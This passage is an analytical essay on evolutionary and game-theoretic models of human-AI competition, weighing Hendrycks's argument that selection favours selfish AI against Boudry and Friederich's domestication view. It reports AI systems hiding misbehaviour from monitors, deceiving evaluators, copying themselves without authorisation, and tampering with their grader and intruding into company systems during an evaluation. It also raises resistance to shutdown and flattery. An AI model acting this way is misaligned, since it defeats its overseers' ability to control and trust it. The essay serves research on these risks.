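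The same study gives mixed evidence for the assumption that greater capability restrains conflict. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The larger networks made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, that was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it was hunting together rather than alone. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, which summarises the work, says that greater capacity may produce more or less cooperation, depending on the situation. A simulation in which capability always makes escalation less worthwhile leaves out cases like Gathering, where larger networks increased aggression.

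## Whether AI and humans meet the theory's assumptions

An evolutionary model of humans and AI assumes that strategies differ, that copying preserves them, and that strategies with higher payoffs are copied more. These three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI will meet them. The mathematics also requires payoffs to be comparable and the game to stay the same while strategies are copied.

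### Five conditions

Human strategies vary. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, some people always defected and others cooperated. AI agents vary too, and Hendrycks expects them to vary more as companies, armies and private users adapt them to different needs. But millions of agents can run on a few models, so they vary less than their number suggests.

Copying a model's weights preserves its behaviour, but a new version may play quite differently from the old one, as Affonso found for successive OpenAI and Google models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* uses the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying:

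change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to copy.

*z* is any trait, *f* is fitness, *f̄* is average fitness, and the last average weights each parent by its number of copies. Suppose half of all AI agents cooperate (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0), and that cooperators leave 1.2 copies each while the others leave 0.8. The first term is 0.1, so selection alone would raise cooperation from 50% to 60%. If retraining turns 30% of the new cooperators into defectors, the second term is −0.18 and cooperation falls to 42%, even though cooperators have higher fitness. People also copy imperfectly, like the participants who lost a good solution because it went against their biases.

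It is harder to establish whether copying depends on payoff. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to score better on a training objective. That objective may have little to do with the payoffs of any game the model later plays.

There is little direct evidence on which behaviours developers keep. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry asserts that AI companies invariably retrain models that deceive. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has produced models with better scores on alignment tests. Even if both are right, retraining can hide a behaviour without removing it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which models penalised for misbehaviour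 visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it when the pressure was strong.

The evidence on users is no better. Hendrycks gives the example of people leaving Internet Explorer because it was slow and broke many pages. But it had lasted partly because some websites required it and Microsoft stopped people from removing it, so its share didn't depend only on quality. Willis and colleagues assume that their simulated users copy whoever earns more, but the delegation experiment suggests that real users also care about staying in control.

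Payoffs need a common scale only among players who copy one another. The two-population version of Hawk-Dove compares human Hawks only with human Doves, and AI Hawks only with AI Doves, so it doesn't require a judgment about how many copies of an AI equal a year of human life. Booker and colleagues' model does need a common scale, because a person in it may compare their payoff with an AI's. Even among people, money can be the wrong measure, because it leaves out feelings such as guilt.

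The assumption of a stable game is reasonable if strategies change faster than payoffs do. In the Hawk-Dove example with *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, the two sides took almost ten units of time to separate. If a new model or a new law changes *V* or *C* before then, the populations start moving towards a different outcome. Payoffs might stay the same long enough in ordinary bargaining between people and AI shopping agents, but they probably won't in the overall relationship between humanity and AI.

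### Hendrycks's argument from competition to selfishness

Hendrycks doesn't assume that anyone will set out to build selfish AI. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and governments compete, so they hand over work to AI wherever it is cheaper or better than people. After months without needing to correct it, they cut back on checking.
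2. Different users give their agents different limits. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often get better results.
3. Competitors copy whatever gets results. This spreads agents that are useful, but also agents that only seem useful, that are hard to switch off, or that gather influence.
4. Such agents weaken human control, and AI takes over more of the work of designing new AI. The intentions of the original designers then matter less, and selection matters more.

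The claim about weaker limits depends on how well the law works. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company 10 and regulators catch it one time in five. Any fine above 50 then makes the law-abiding agent more profitable. Hendrycks allows for this, since his example of a weakly constrained agent is one that risks breaking the law when fines don't exceed profits. It is unclear whether governments will keep penalties high enough and detection good enough as agents get better at hiding what they do.

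Hendrycks also contrasts IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect, with later systems that taught themselves and were harder to understand. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they selected for selfishness.

Cooperation often evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would extend to humans and AI. He argues that reciprocity would work only while people have something to offer AI, and that selection for helping relatives would lead AI to favour other AI. Lo and Zhao's restoration model gives a partial exception as long as AI depends on people to recover from failures.

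### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make it selfish. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many docile and obedient animals because breeders prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

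Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. AI now does much more of the design work, but people still allocate the computing resources. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development also differs from ordinary biological evolution because companies borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and because engineers can make large changes on purpose.

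Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal AI. Competition doesn't always favour safety either. Boudry and Friederich's examples, aviation and nuclear power, became safer under a combination of competition, regulation, liability and public demand. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it went "feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources.

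In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. They are less reassured by breeding. As Boudry quotes them, farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent with access to computers and money can do much more.

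They also object that many different users and companies now shape AI, some of them with bad intentions. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. This answers the claim that selection is blind, but the result could still be harmful. Boudry compares AI designed to hold people's attention to cigarettes designed to be addictive.

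A stronger objection, from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*, is that people can test a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which may miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet a million uses would produce about ten. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But an AI, unlike a dog, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

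Boudry further argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This overlooks the choice between versions. If evaluators prefer a version because it misled them, they will keep it and build on it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* proves a similar result, that selection increases both real ability and deception when deceiving human judges adds to fitness on top of ability. No AI has to want anything for this to happen, and people can remain in control of reproduction throughout. The paper proposes allocating resources by objective performance on a well-defined task, though much of what people want from AI is hard to score that way.

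### Facts that would decide the dispute

Flattery by chatbots is commonly cited as evidence, but it cannot settle whether AI is undergoing domestication or harmful selection, because both sides expect it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI that satisfies users, and concludes that the danger is flattery that confirms unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also predicts flattery, as a way for AI to appear useful.

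A record of the versions that developers tested, with the reasons they released some and dropped others, would be more informative. It would support Boudry and Friederich if versions that deceived evaluators or resisted shutdown were consistently less likely to survive, including those whose behaviour was discovered only later. It would support Hendrycks's argument if such versions survived more often because they performed better, and if these traits grew stronger from one version to the next.

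It also matters how many running copies of AI exist because a person decided to create them. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but an ecosystem scenario would also require the copies to survive outside human control, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Boudry expects that someone will eventually release such systems, and that attempts to eradicate them would favour the copies best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a continuing contest like the one with computer viruses, in which defenders use AI too.

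Real systems aren't always easy to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, including the code they use to improve themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds for cases like this, so that regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require controls.

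### Different speeds

Hendrycks suggests that many AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes, while a human generation takes decades. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* estimates that there are currently 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, based on training and deployment cycles of three months to a year. Neither comparison applies when strategies spread by imitation, because people can change strategy without having children. A company may leave its model unchanged for months, so AI can change more slowly than individuals, who may switch strategy after one bad round of an experiment, but faster than institutions such as legislatures, which may take years to pass a law.

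A difference in how fast the two sides change strategy can reverse a model's prediction, sometimes in favour of the slower side. In the two-population Hawk-Dove game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, suppose 52% of humans and 60% of AI agents start as Hawks. If both sides change at the same speed, AI ends up all Hawk and humans all Dove. If AI changes more than about 26 times as fast, AI ends up all Dove and humans all Hawk. This is because most humans are still Hawks while the AI agents adjust, so AI Doves do better than AI Hawks. Once most AI agents are Doves, human Hawks do better than human Doves.

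### Copies that change together

The usual equations assume that players switch strategy one at a time. A developer can change millions of AI agents with one update, and the change may have nothing to do with their payoffs. In the ten-round games described at the start, Tit for Tat needed about 6% of the population to take over from Always Defect. An update that turned a tenth of all agents into Tit for Tat players would pass that threshold at once. Another update could end cooperation that had looked stable just as quickly.

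Shared models also make luck more important. If a million agents copy one another independently, a new strategy that does no better or worse than the others has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. If the agents run on five models and each replacement changes a whole model, the chance is one in five.

Correlation between copies' choices can also change which behaviour selection favours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently whether to help people, so some of them are always insured against a failure. If all the copies make the same choice in each generation, mixing the two behaviours gives no such insurance, and the best lineage nearly always does one or the other. In the earlier numerical example, if people restore every aligned copy and a quarter of the self-directed ones, the fastest-growing lineage of independent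 copies is one-third aligned. If all copies act together, the fastest-growing lineage is entirely self-directed, but it becomes entirely aligned if people restore no self-directed copies. A small change in how accurately people direct their help could therefore have a much larger effect than in the model with independent copies.

### Agents that plan

Selection responds only to payoffs that someone has already received, so a strategy that takes a loss now for a larger gain later can spread only if it already exists and happens to survive the loss. A planning agent can choose such a strategy because it expects the gain. People can also act before anyone has had a bad outcome, for instance by banning a dangerous system before its release.

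When AI designs new AI, planning also affects which strategies appear. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs, each produced by the one before it. In this model, immediate fitness is a poor guide to long-run success. If a design leaves three copies but each descendant leaves only one, it has three descendants after four generations, while a design whose line leaves two copies each time has 16. Average fitness can fall indefinitely if each design produces worse successors. It approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of reproducing a "locked" copy of itself. These copies guard against losing a good design.

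Planning agents can also target the process that selects them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boudry and Friederich would not call this Darwinian, because a Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations. They may be right, but then showing that AI agents are not under natural selection would not show that they are safe.

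### Humans and AI as two planning players

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use classical game theory to argue that humans and AI are likely to face a Prisoner's Dilemma under present law. In this dilemma, each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, although the conflict would be very costly. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes this as one of the first explicit game-theoretic analyses of relations between humans and artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks).

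The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate this, with attacking in place of defecting. Repeating the game, the usual remedy, doesn't help much here because a side that has lost permanently can't retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI some of the private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and own property. In an earlier version of the article, they stress that only some rights would make people safer. These two matter because they make trade possible, and either side would lose its future gains from trade by attacking.

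If those gains are worth *G* to each side, mutual peace pays 3 + *G*. When *G* is above 2, attacking a peaceful opponent no longer pays, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. If *q* is the probability that the other side will be peaceful, staying peaceful is the better choice when

(3 + *G*)*q* ≥ 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 1/(*G* − 1).

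Each side must believe there is at least a one-third chance that the other will stay peaceful if *G* = 4, and at least a two-thirds chance if *G* = 2.5. AI would therefore have to believe that governments won't revoke its rights, and people would have to believe that AI will keep its contracts even when no court could enforce them.

Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity apply to this proposal too. AI that is better than people at everything might still gain from trading with them, because it could concentrate on what it does best. But it might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use, and once *G* falls below 2, attacking is advantageous again. Hendrycks also warns that people's sympathy for AI could lead to AI rights, which could make AI's power harder to reverse. Property rights in particular would let AI accumulate resources before any conflict began.

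The payoffs are also open to question. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for humans only if they would do better by destroying an AI that was going to leave them alone. If peaceful AI is useful enough, they would attack only out of fear. The AI's payoffs depend on its goals. Suppose it values each point that humans receive at a fraction *w* of one of its own. If humans are peaceful, the AI gets 3 + 3*w* from peace and 5 from attacking, so it prefers peace when *w* is above two-thirds. Above that value, it also does better by staying peaceful if humans attack. Training AI to care about people could therefore change the game without a change in the law, if the training worked.

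Boudry goes further, objecting that present systems have narrow, programmed targets and often consist of many models working together for a short time, so there may be no single player with lasting interests to protect. If so, Salib and Goldstein's model describes a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. The agents' behaviour in OpenAI's evaluation suggests that a temporary group of agents can still pursue a goal in ways that harm others, but it doesn't suggest that such a group would value property or honour a contract.

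### Which questions suit each approach

A planning model suits decisions that a few well-informed actors make once, with consequences they can't undo. A government faces this kind of decision when it considers whether to grant AI property rights or shut down a system it distrusts. No population of governments has tried both options and copied the more successful one, and a government may not get a second chance after a bad choice.

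Evolutionary models are better suited to choices that many people make repeatedly without working out the whole game, such as which negotiating agent to use or whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar chatbot. They can also describe which versions of an AI model survive, if researchers measure fitness by the developers' actual criteria and allow for updates that change many copies at once.

Some policies require analysis of both planning and selection. A regulator who sets a fine for companies whose agents break the law has to anticipate how companies and agents will try to avoid it. The fine then changes the mix of agents in use through selection, and data on which agents companies adopt and abandon could show how.
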